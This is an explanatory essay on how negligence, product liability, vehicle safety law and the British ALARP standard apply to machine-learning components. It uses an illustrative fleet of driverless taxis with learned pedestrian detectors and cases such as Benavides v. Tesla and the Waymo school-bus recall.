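# Legal and engineering standards of reasonable risk for machine learning components

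## Risk, specifications and learned behaviour

Products such as cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices can hurt people. Safety law and safety engineering require this risk to be reasonable, not zero. Courts, regulators and engineers have developed several tests of what "reasonable" means.

Engineers learned to apply those tests to software by writing down what it should do and then checking that it did. Many products now contain machine learning components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. One example is the part of a driverless car that detects pedestrians in camera images. Nobody writes out its behaviour in advance, so it is not obvious how a manufacturer would show, or a regulator would judge, that the risk it adds is reasonable.

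### The vocabulary of risk

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people encounter the hazard, how often a dangerous event follows, and what chance they have of avoiding or limiting the harm. For example, a taxi moving along a street full of people is a hazard. At 5 miles an hour the risk is small because people can step aside and a collision seldom kills, but at 40 the risk is much larger.

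Some risk always remains after safety measures, and this is called residual risk. ISO/IEC therefore define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. They warn that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and advise drafters to write "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet".

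How much risk is tolerable depends heavily on context. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a single aircraft type, for which the tolerable risk differs between commercial and military use. For an automated driving system (hardware and software that perform the whole driving task), engineers describe the context as an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which they design the system to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, includes limits on environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road type. If a system's domain is dry freeways in daylight, a finding that its risk is tolerable there does not show that the risk would be tolerable on a city street in the rain.

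### From hazard to test in written software

Engineers designing software to keep a taxi's doors locked while it moves, for example, begin with the hazard that a door could open at speed and a passenger could fall out. They estimate the risk and set a safety goal that the doors stay shut while the taxi is moving. They refine this goal into a software requirement that the lock stays on if the speed reading is missing or above a threshold, here an illustrative 3 miles an hour. A programmer turns the requirement into a few lines of code. Testers then try the lock at 2, 3 and 4 miles an hour, and once more with the speed sensor unplugged.

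Each test traces back to a requirement, each requirement to the safety goal, and the goal to the hazard. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe this traceability as an important part of a car's safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. Engineers often draw the process as a V, with requirements and design down the left side, code at the bottom, and checks of progressively larger parts of the system up the right.

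Verification checks whether engineers built the system as specified. It should catch the error if the programmer typed "below" where the requirement has "above". Validation checks whether the system serves its purpose safely. For example, the door lock might meet its requirement but trap passengers inside after a crash destroys the speed sensor. Only validation would find this problem, because the code correctly implements a wrong requirement.

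The written requirement covers every speed, including those nobody tested, and a reviewer can read the code and see that it does the same. This is why conventional software safety relies so little on measured error rates, and why a door lock does not have to be tested over a hundred million miles of driving. In Salay and Czarnecki's summary, the guiding principle is roughly that developing software with enough rigour will reduce the residual risk from software failure to an acceptable level.

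### What changes when behaviour is learned

Automation by itself does not break this chain. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) that automated trains such as London's Docklands Light Railway have good safety records. Barriers restrict access to the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic, so engineers can describe in advance most of what a train will meet. A car on an open street has no such protection, and people can only partly define its task ("drive safely across town").

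To build a pedestrian detector, engineers collect images in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's millions or billions of numbers to reduce a loss function, a score of the model's errors on those images. The trained model may work very well, but none of these numbers corresponds to a requirement, so engineers cannot find the model's gaps by reading them.

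Engineers might try to repair the chain by writing the missing requirement. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and there seems to be no complete answer. A pedestrian may be crouching, pushing a bicycle, wearing a carnival costume or hidden behind a van except for one arm. Partial rules are possible. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) suggest that engineers could discard any detected "pedestrian" over nine feet tall. This rule removes some false alarms but doesn't help with pedestrians the detector missed.

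In practice the examples replace the specification, but they are a poor substitute because they include only the cases somebody happened to collect, while a requirement covers every case of a certain kind. The National Academies conclude that a specification made of data will always be incomplete, since nobody can gather every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, where an input between two training examples gets a response between their labels, but nothing guarantees this. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

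Without a specification, engineers also lose many of their usual methods. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software methods in ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommended it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer applied, even if people could read the model. With a specification but an unreadable model, nearly all the testing methods still applied, but only about a quarter of the verification methods did. Engineers must therefore rely mostly on testing, which gives statistical results for a learned component.

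Machine learning breaks only part of the chain from hazard to implementation. Engineers can still write "detect pedestrians in the vehicle's path" as a requirement, trace it up to the hazard of hitting someone, and specify what the training data must contain. McDermid and colleagues hold that established safety methods need supplementing rather than replacing, which seems right for this upper part of the chain. The gap is lower down, where nobody can check the model's learned parameters line by line against a requirement that anyone can understand.

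### Averages and rare cases

A detector's accuracy is an average over a data set, so it can be high even if the detector is dangerously unreliable for a small group. For example, a test set might contain 100,000 pedestrians, of whom 1,000 use wheelchairs. If the detector misses 400 of the wheelchair users and 600 of the other 99,000 pedestrians, it detects 99% of pedestrians overall but only 60% of wheelchair users.

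Training tends to produce this pattern. An algorithm that minimises average error gains more from a small improvement on common cases than from a large one on rare cases, and the National Academies describe it as trading away performance on rare cases for performance on common ones. Average error also depends on how often each kind of case occurs. If the same detector is used near a rehabilitation hospital where one pedestrian in ten uses a wheelchair, its overall miss rate rises from 1% to about 4.5%, though the detector is unchanged. Engineers call such a mismatch between the training data and the data encountered in use "distribution shift". The same problem occurs in medical imaging when a system trained on a university hospital's patients is used at a hospital with a very different population.

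Engineers can divide the operational design domain into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors would do more harm. This helps with the rare cases they have anticipated. For other rare cases, they have to assume that the data already vary in all the ways that matter, and the National Academies find that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

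The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which researchers consider excellent on ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs), with failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. They judge the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is rough, because an ImageNet error is one wrong label on one photograph, whereas safety standards generally count dangerous failures per hour of operation. A taxi's cameras also take many pictures of the same pedestrian, and a radar or lidar may detect a person whom the cameras miss. The comparison therefore does not prove that a vehicle with a learned detector must be unsafe, but it does show that the vehicle's designers have to plan for a component that will regularly be wrong.

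### Retraining

When a programmer changes the speed threshold in the door lock, other engineers can work out which functions use that threshold and retest them. They cannot narrow down the retesting in this way for a neural network, because it uses the same parameters to process every image. A change meant to improve the detection of people on scooters may also alter the result for a woman with an umbrella.

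Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured this effect in image classifiers. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In one ImageNet comparison, they replaced a classifier with a newer one that also covered additional categories. Errors on the original categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the test images went from right to wrong. Out of every 10,000 images, about 940 were newly right and 614 newly wrong. In a related comparison, their own training method reduced but did not eliminate negative flips, which fell from 9.15% to 6.02%. The images were photographs of assorted objects and the update was large, so these percentages should not be applied to pedestrian detectors. The results do show that an update can improve a model's average accuracy while causing new failures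 in cases the old model handled correctly.

Retraining one component can also make another perform worse. In some "end-to-end" driving systems, the perception model passes the driving policy a set of internal numbers instead of a list of named objects. Retraining the perception model may change what those numbers represent, and the unchanged policy then drives worse. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, repaired the mismatch with a small translation layer between the two. In their hardest test, which moved from real-world recordings to a driving simulator, the repaired system kept over 91% of its original driving score, and the repair took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 for the alternative. However, the repaired system still drives somewhat differently from the one whose safety had already been assessed.

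Operators cannot avoid these problems by never updating a model, because streets change, for example when new kinds of vehicle appear. The National Academies say that systems in open environments require a continuing cycle of noticing novelties, collecting data and retraining. Each round of retraining puts some of the earlier safety evidence in doubt.

### A fleet of driverless taxis

One example will serve from here on. All of its figures are illustrative, and none describes a real company.

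An operator runs 1,000 driverless taxis, which together cover 50 million miles a year. Each taxi has a learned pedestrian detector. Human drivers on the same streets would cause one serious pedestrian collision per 10 million miles. The operator has set its own limit at one per 20 million miles.

| | Serious pedestrian collisions | Expected in a year of 50 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1 per 10 million miles | 5 |
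| Operator's limit | 1 per 20 million miles | 2.5 |

These are long-run rates, and the number of collisions will vary from year to year. If collisions happen independently, a fleet running exactly at the operator's limit would still have five or more collisions in about one year out of nine.

The limit also applies to collisions rather than to the detector's mistakes. Most missed detections will hurt nobody, because the detector finds the person a moment later or the person was never in the taxi's path. Someone therefore has to work out how often, and in which situations, the detector can fail while keeping the whole fleet within 2.5 serious collisions a year.

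### Four families of standard

Whether 2.5 is low enough depends on which standard the operator has to meet. There are four main families:

- **Unreasonable risk.** The product must be free of any risk that society or the law judges unacceptable in the circumstances.
- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).** Those responsible must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.
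- **Comparison with existing risk.** The new system must cause no more harm than what it replaces, or, under the stricter requirement of a positive risk balance, less.
- **The competent driver.** An automated vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

A single set of rules may draw on more than one family. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) quotes a central principle of the draft UN rules, which demands both freedom from "unreasonable safety risk" and the level of a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports both demands in the approved rules.

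All four require somebody to judge how the taxis will behave on streets and in situations that no test has covered. A written requirement and readable code support that judgement for the door lock. For the pedestrian detector, the evidence is test results from a sample of situations, for a version of the model that the operator may soon replace. Can such evidence show that the remaining risk is reasonable under any of the four?

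## Unreasonable risk in negligence, product liability and vehicle safety law

Suppose the operator also makes the driving system, and one of its taxis hits a woman in a wheelchair. The crash raises three legal questions, and a "yes" to one does not imply a "yes" to the others.

| Question | Body of law | Who decides | Usual result of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the company careless? | Negligence | A court, after an injury | Damages |
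| Is the product defective? | Product liability | A court, after an injury | Damages, even if the company took care |
| Does the vehicle have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk? | Vehicle safety law | A regulator, subject to the courts, with or without an injury | A recall of every affected vehicle |

### Negligence and the cost of precautions

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to somebody else. The best-known attempt to make "reasonable" precise comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody was on board to call for help. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of taking adequate precautions. A company is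 negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, the right-hand side is the expected loss that the precaution would avert.

The taxi operator could add a second sensor to help the cameras find pedestrians, at a cost of £2,000 per taxi, or £2 million for the fleet of 1,000. A fleet running at the operator's limit would have 12.5 serious pedestrian collisions in five years, and engineers estimate that the sensor would avert 2.5 of them. If each collision causes a loss of £500,000, the sensor averts £1.25 million of harm. The sensor's cost (B) is larger than the harm it averts (P × L), so under the Hand formula the operator is not negligent if it leaves the sensor out. The answer would change if the sensor cost less than £1,250 per taxi. It might also change under the ALARP standard, which allows the operator to omit a precaution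 only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

The result also depends on which precaution the injured person's lawyer proposes. Suppose that 200 of the taxis work mainly around hospitals and stations, and that 1.5 of the 2.5 avoidable collisions would happen there. Equipping only those taxis costs £400,000 and prevents £750,000 of harm, so it would be negligent not to do it. Equipping the other 800 costs £1.6 million and prevents only £500,000 of harm. A company that considers the fleet only as a whole would miss the case for equipping the 200.

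The least certain number in the calculation is the 2.5 collisions. Engineers have to estimate how often the cameras will miss someone whom the second sensor would have found, on streets they have only sampled. If the true figure could be anywhere from one collision to six, the benefit lies between £500,000 and £3 million, and the formula gives no clear answer. Hand acknowledged this problem two years after the barge case, writing in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the cost of care is the only one of the three quantities that can ever be measured, and often even that cannot. American juries seldom hear the formula, and judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person or company would have done.

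Juries may also dislike this kind of calculation. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. There was evidence that managers had known of cheap improvements and decided against them to save money. The jury had awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. An operator that keeps the sensor calculation on file can show that it considered the risk, but it also has to explain to a jury why it valued a serious injury at £500,000.

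The operator could not rule out negligence just by showing that no competitor fits a second sensor. Hand rejected that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank a barge from each tow. Other tugs had heard the weather warnings by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers, which were not yet standard equipment. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. "Courts must in the end say what is required", he wrote. Industry custom and compliance with a voluntary engineering standard are both evidence of what is reasonable, but neither settles the question.

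### Defective products

The injured woman may find it hard to prove that anyone was careless. She can instead sue under strict product liability, which requires her to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly welded bracket on one taxi. A design defect is present in every unit. The third kind is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings.

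A learned component is hard to classify under this scheme. All 1,000 taxis run an identical copy of the pedestrian detector, so if it misses 40% of wheelchair users, it does so in every taxi, which looks like a design defect. One could argue that it is more like a manufacturing defect, because the company intended to detect wheelchair users and training went wrong. But a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, and nobody wrote down a design for the model's parameters.

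Courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the **risk-utility test**, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk without raising the price or reducing usefulness too much. This is close to the Hand formula, but it assesses the product instead of the company's conduct. The alternative can be the same hardware with better training data. Suppose that spending £200,000 to collect and label pictures of wheelchair users would avert one serious collision over five years. On the same valuation, the benefit is £500,000, and a court could find the existing detector defective because the company had not collected and labelled those pictures.

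It is difficult to prove that the alternative would have been safer. An engineer can test a different bracket on its own, but a detector retrained on more wheelchair users may become worse at detecting other people. Ricci and colleagues found that image classifiers got some cases wrong that they had previously got right. The plaintiff's expert may therefore have to train the alternative model and test it widely, which requires data and computing power that mostly belong to the defendant.

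Under the **consumer-expectation test**, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiff does not need to show an alternative design, which helps when nobody outside the company can build one. The test works less well where ordinary people have no clear expectations. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's supreme court confined it to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge the product. Most people know that a car must stop for a school bus, but few know how soon a camera should detect a cyclist against a low sun.

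### The EU's new directive

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law with such products in mind. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older products. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectation test, but the standard is what the public is entitled to expect rather than what a particular buyer expected.

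The directive lists software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or separately. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. They must also look beyond the day of sale if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example by sending it updates. Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence is no longer available if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the software is under the manufacturer's control. If a taxi receives a new detector every month and the June version introduces a fault, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the version it shipped in January was sound.

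Manufacturers keep the "development-risk" defence, which exempts them from liability if no one could have discovered the defect using the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of sale or while they still controlled the product. The standard is the general state of knowledge, not what one company's engineers knew. Member states may withhold the defence in some circumstances.

It is unclear how the defence applies to a learned component. The company might argue that nobody could have known the detector would fail on a particular combination of poncho, rain and headlights. The plaintiff would answer that everyone in the field knows detectors fail on rare cases, and that a test with ponchos would have revealed this failure. The plaintiff seems to have the stronger argument for any case that a tester could reasonably have thought of, but it is harder to say how far the foreseeability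 of learned failures extends.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut these presumptions, but in practice it bears more of the burden when a model is hard to interpret.

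### Benavides v. Tesla

The most prominent American verdict so far concerns a driver-assistance system, which a human has to supervise, rather than an automated driving system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

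Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed a manufacturing defect claim but let the design defect and failure-to-warn claims go to the jury. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers use it on roads like this one. They also argued that the car did too little to check that drivers were paying attention, and that Tesla's marketing encouraged people to trust the system too much. Tesla blamed only McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

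On 1 August 2025 the jury found for the plaintiffs on both claims. It put their losses at about $129 million and assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and two-thirds to McGee. Tesla's share came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 Bloom refused its request to overturn the verdict, which left the company to appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

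One jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and jurors do not explain their reasoning, but the plaintiffs' theories are still informative. The plaintiffs could accept that the vision system would sometimes fail and attack Tesla's decisions about where to let drivers use it, how closely to monitor them and what to tell them. They did not need to prove that the system should have recognised a parked car at the end of a road. Plaintiffs could make similar arguments about the 12.5 collisions in the taxi example. If the operator knew that its detector was weak at night around hospitals, its decision to send taxis there at night would be easier to attack than the detector.

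### The US Safety Act

Negligence and product liability law compensate people after an injury, while the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 is meant to prevent injuries. The Act defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents", and against unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents happen. A manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect must tell the owners and, since amendments in 1974, repair the defect at its own expense. If the manufacturer does not act, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order it to do so, and the government can enforce the order in court.

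The Act says very little about what a defect is. The first appeals court to rule on the question was the D.C. Circuit, in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975). The case concerned pickup truck wheels that broke. General Motors (GM) blamed owners who had overloaded the trucks with heavy campers, and argued that only failures within the weight limits in the owner's manual should count. The government argued that a large number of failures was enough to show a defect, whatever had caused them.

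The court rejected both positions. It held that a vehicle or component is defective if normal operation produces "a significant number of failures". Normal operation includes misuse that a manufacturer should foresee, such as moderate overloading, but excludes ordinary wear and gross abuse. For a part meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government can rely on the number of failures without showing their cause. The manufacturer must then prove that unforeseeable abuse was responsible. The court sent the case back because GM was entitled to try to prove this.

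The D.C. Circuit found clear evidence of a "significant" number of wheel failures even though the failure rate was low. The government had statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, and a statistician projected that a fuller survey would have found 1,503. GM had fitted 810,000 of these wheels, so even the projected figure was below two in a thousand.

The court also explained that Congress included the word "unreasonable" to signal a "commonsense" balance between safety and cost. Manufacturers need not build brakes that never wear out, or a wheel that survives four times its specified load. The court did not ask GM or the government to calculate this balance, though it resembles the Hand formula. It also held that common-law rules on fault and liability do not control the Act, which Congress had designed as a preventive supplement to them.

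In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the D.C. Circuit considered whether a low injury forecast could show that a defect did not pose an unreasonable risk. The pitman arm, a part of the steering, could snap on Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960, causing the driver to lose control. GM accepted that this was a defect but denied that it made the cars unreasonably dangerous, because the arms broke mainly during parking and other slow manoeuvres. Its expert predicted one incapacitating injury and one lesser injury over the remaining lives of the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road, with less than a 1% chance of a death.

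The trial judge accepted this analysis and ruled for GM. The appeals court reversed in a few sentences. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for cars from neighbouring years, arms had failed while people were driving, and when an arm failed, the driver lost control. The majority held that these undisputed facts were enough to show an unreasonable risk.

Judge Harold Leventhal, who had written the 1975 opinion, dissented in part. He distinguished the occasional "lemon", a risk that buyers accept as part of owning a car, from a systematic defect in a whole class of cars. He would have presumed that a systematic defect in a vital part was unreasonable but let the manufacturer rebut this with good data, and he thought GM's data were insufficient. He added that early in a car model's life the government should not have to wait to see how many people get hurt. Although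 his distinction is not the court's holding, it is useful for learned components, because an error shared by every copy of a learned model is systematic.

Later courts built on both cases. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia treated any defect that causes a loss of control as presumptively an unreasonable risk. In *United States v. General Motors* (1988), the D.C. Circuit credited the two earlier decisions with giving content to the Act's key term. The government lost this later dispute, over cars that skidded when their brakes locked, because any car can skid and it had not proved that a defect caused these skids.

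These cases suggest that a good average safety record is a weak defence for the taxi operator. Even if its fleet causes half as many serious pedestrian collisions as human drivers would, NHTSA could treat a repeated failure to slow for people in wheelchairs as a defect, much as a low forecast of injuries did not protect GM. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or design problem that it can connect with a pattern of incidents, and has not historically asked whether the vehicle reduces risk overall.

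### Recalls of driving behaviour

Investigators can count wheel failures because a wheel either breaks or holds. A pedestrian detector makes small errors all the time, most of which have no effect, so counting every missed detection as a failure would make every learned detector defective. It makes more sense to count failures of the whole vehicle, such as driving through a red light, as investigators do in practice.

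Koopman and Widen give the example of a recall of a driving automation system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The software was working as its designers intended. Another recall followed at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles that injured 15 people and killed one. The defect in that case was a pattern of crashes rather than a single error that an engineer could reproduce. The common theme was that people could use the system outside the conditions it was designed for, and it did too little to keep drivers watching the road.

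The recall of Waymo's driverless taxis over school buses shows how this works for an automated driving system. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around such a bus. In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*), because the software could cause a car to slow or stop for the bus and then pass it anyway. Waymo had installed a correction on every affected car by 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall. It reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

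The correction may not have worked. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that school officials had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026.

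The query is not a finding against Waymo, and the evidence is hard to interpret from outside. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA's public filing conceals the total number of incidents. Calculating a rate requires that number and the miles driven. If there had been 40 incidents before the correction and 60 after it, while the cars' encounters with school buses tripled, the rate per encounter would have halved. Even at that lower rate, 60 incidents of cars passing stopped school buses could still be a significant number of failures under the 1975 test. Waymo's reply also has a gap, since a car can pass a bus illegally without a police officer or a camera there to record it.

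### What the courts and regulators inspected

In the wheel case, the government relied on a count of broken wheels. In the steering case, spare-part sales were important evidence. NHTSA opened the school bus query before it knew what had caused the later incidents, and it has looked at what the cars did on the road. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* focused on Tesla's choices. None of these outcomes depended on reading a model's parameters.

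This makes the law easier to apply to learned components than one might expect. Judges and regulators can establish that a car hit a pedestrian without a specification of what a pedestrian is. They can also use traffic law, which has written rules for much of what the car does, even if the model has no written rules. In *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, Fischer (2026) notes that the US Department of Transportation regards a traffic violation by an automated vehicle as possible evidence of a safety defect.

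Evidence from behaviour usually comes late, however. NHTSA depends heavily on companies to report crashes. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reported crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. The agency says that following up crash reports, which also cover driver-assistance systems, contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. The reports are useful, but each describes a crash that has already happened, and a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone may not appear in them.

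Repairs to machine learning components are also harder to check than mechanical repairs. Replacing a defective type of wheel with a stronger one gives the owner good reason to think the problem is over, but when a company retrains a model or changes the software around it, the regulator has to watch the cars again to see whether the problem is over. Nearly a year passed between Waymo's correction and the query into whether it had worked.

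### Testing before the crash

NHTSA could avoid some of this delay with a standard that vehicles have to meet before they go on sale. Manufacturers already certify for themselves that their vehicles comply with many US federal motor vehicle safety standards. These standards cover things like brakes, lamps and windscreen wipers, but none tests how well an automated system drives.

NHTSA asked for public comment on the problem in its *framework for automated driving system safety* (2020), but this did not lead to a driving standard. On 10 March 2026 it announced a new rulemaking on the performance of automated driving systems (RIN 2127-AM99). The first formal step is an advance notice, which invites comment before the agency proposes a rule. NHTSA had planned to publish the notice in October 2026 and, according to Fischer, was still developing it in early September. The agency wants to identify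 "behavioral competencies", the driving tasks a vehicle must be able to perform, and find repeatable tests and safety measures for each. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that officials aim to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

By law, a federal vehicle safety standard must be practicable and objective. Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". This is straightforward for brakes, since a car that stops within the required distance on the test track will probably do so on a similar road. It is harder for a learned driving system. If the test always uses the same school bus on the same street, a company can train its system on very similar scenes, and a pass will be weak evidence of how the system handles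 other buses and streets. NHTSA could make a pass more informative by varying the scenes and keeping some of them secret, but manufacturers could then no longer be certain of the result in advance.

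## As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires more of a company than the Hand formula does. Employers must reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a standard that comes from a court case about a death in a coal mine.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

Part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, his widow sued, and the National Coal Board replied that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. CASCAIDr's summary of the case (2017) explains that an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the failure was not "reasonably practicable".

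In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Lord Justice Asquith said a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner has done enough only if there is a "gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Board lost because it had not proved this.

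The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies the same idea by requiring employers to protect their workers, and other people whom their work endangers, "so far as is reasonably practicable". As in the mine case, an employer accused under the Act has to prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable, whereas in an ordinary negligence claim the injured person has to prove that the precaution was worth taking.

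The police and vehicle regulators handle most collisions on British roads, so the 1974 Act would not be the taxi operator's main concern. The fleet is still a fair test case for the standard, because the operator is an employer whose work puts the public at risk.

### Three bands of risk

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, judges risks. The HSE sorts them into three bands by a person's yearly chance of being killed. The figures that divide the bands are guidelines, not legal limits.

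| Band | Workers | Members of the public | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Continue if the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep existing precautions working |

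Regulators use the bands in the table to decide where to spend their time, but the legal duty applies to risks of every size, including those in the lowest band. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025) explains this to inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees British nuclear sites. A company can therefore break the law over a broadly acceptable risk if it has ignored a cheap improvement. It can also meet its ALARP duty while a risk remains unacceptable, if nothing practicable would reduce that risk.

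The band also depends on whose risk the company calculates. Suppose the taxis serve a city of a million people, and one serious pedestrian collision in five is fatal. At the operator's limit of 2.5 serious collisions a year, the fleet would kill one pedestrian every two years. An average resident's risk is then 1 in 2 million a year, which is broadly acceptable. But if 2,000 residents use wheelchairs and suffer a tenth of the deaths, each one's risk is 1 in 40,000 a year, well inside the middle band.

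### Good practice comes before arithmetic

Most companies never do an ALARP calculation. They follow what regulators call relevant good practice, meaning precautions that normally reduce the risk far enough in similar circumstances. For example, a factory that fits the standard guard to a standard press does not have to calculate how many injuries the guard will prevent.

ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight a court would probably give them. Officially approved codes of practice rank highest, followed by regulators' published guidance, other written sources such as international standards, and unwritten industry practice. "Good" here means good enough, not the best that anyone has achieved. A company may legally depart from good practice, but it should expect to show that its own method is at least as safe. ONR does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to drop good practice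 without an equivalent replacement.

For new technology, good practice is only a starting point. The company then has to answer ONR's two questions: what more could it do, and why shouldn't it do it?

### Calculating gross disproportion

No court has fixed the point at which disproportion becomes gross. ONR's guide repeats the factors that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, about 2 when the risk is low and around 10 when it is higher. ONR treats such figures as support for a mostly qualitative argument.

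Under the Hand formula, the taxi operator could leave out its second sensor, because the £2 million cost is 1.6 times the £1.25 million of harm averted. If a cost is disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the harm averted, the operator would have to spend up to £3.75 million, so it must fit the sensor. The operator's finances would not change this, since ONR disregards whether a particular company can afford a measure.

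Dividing the purchase complicates this result. The ratio is 0.53 for the 200 taxis that work around hospitals and stations, but 3.2 for the other 800. At a factor of 3, the operator must equip the 200 but can argue for leaving out the rest. ONR expects companies to consider partial measures, mainly so that they do not reject a whole improvement because one part is too expensive, but here doing so also gives the operator a case for equipping fewer taxis.

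All of this assumes the sensor would prevent 20% of the fleet's 12.5 serious pedestrian collisions. Suppose the engineers can say only that the figure is between 5% and 60%.

| Collisions averted | Benefit over five years | Cost divided by benefit | Result if gross disproportion begins at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £312,500 | 6.4 | May leave it out |
| 20% | £1.25 million | 1.6 | Must fit it |
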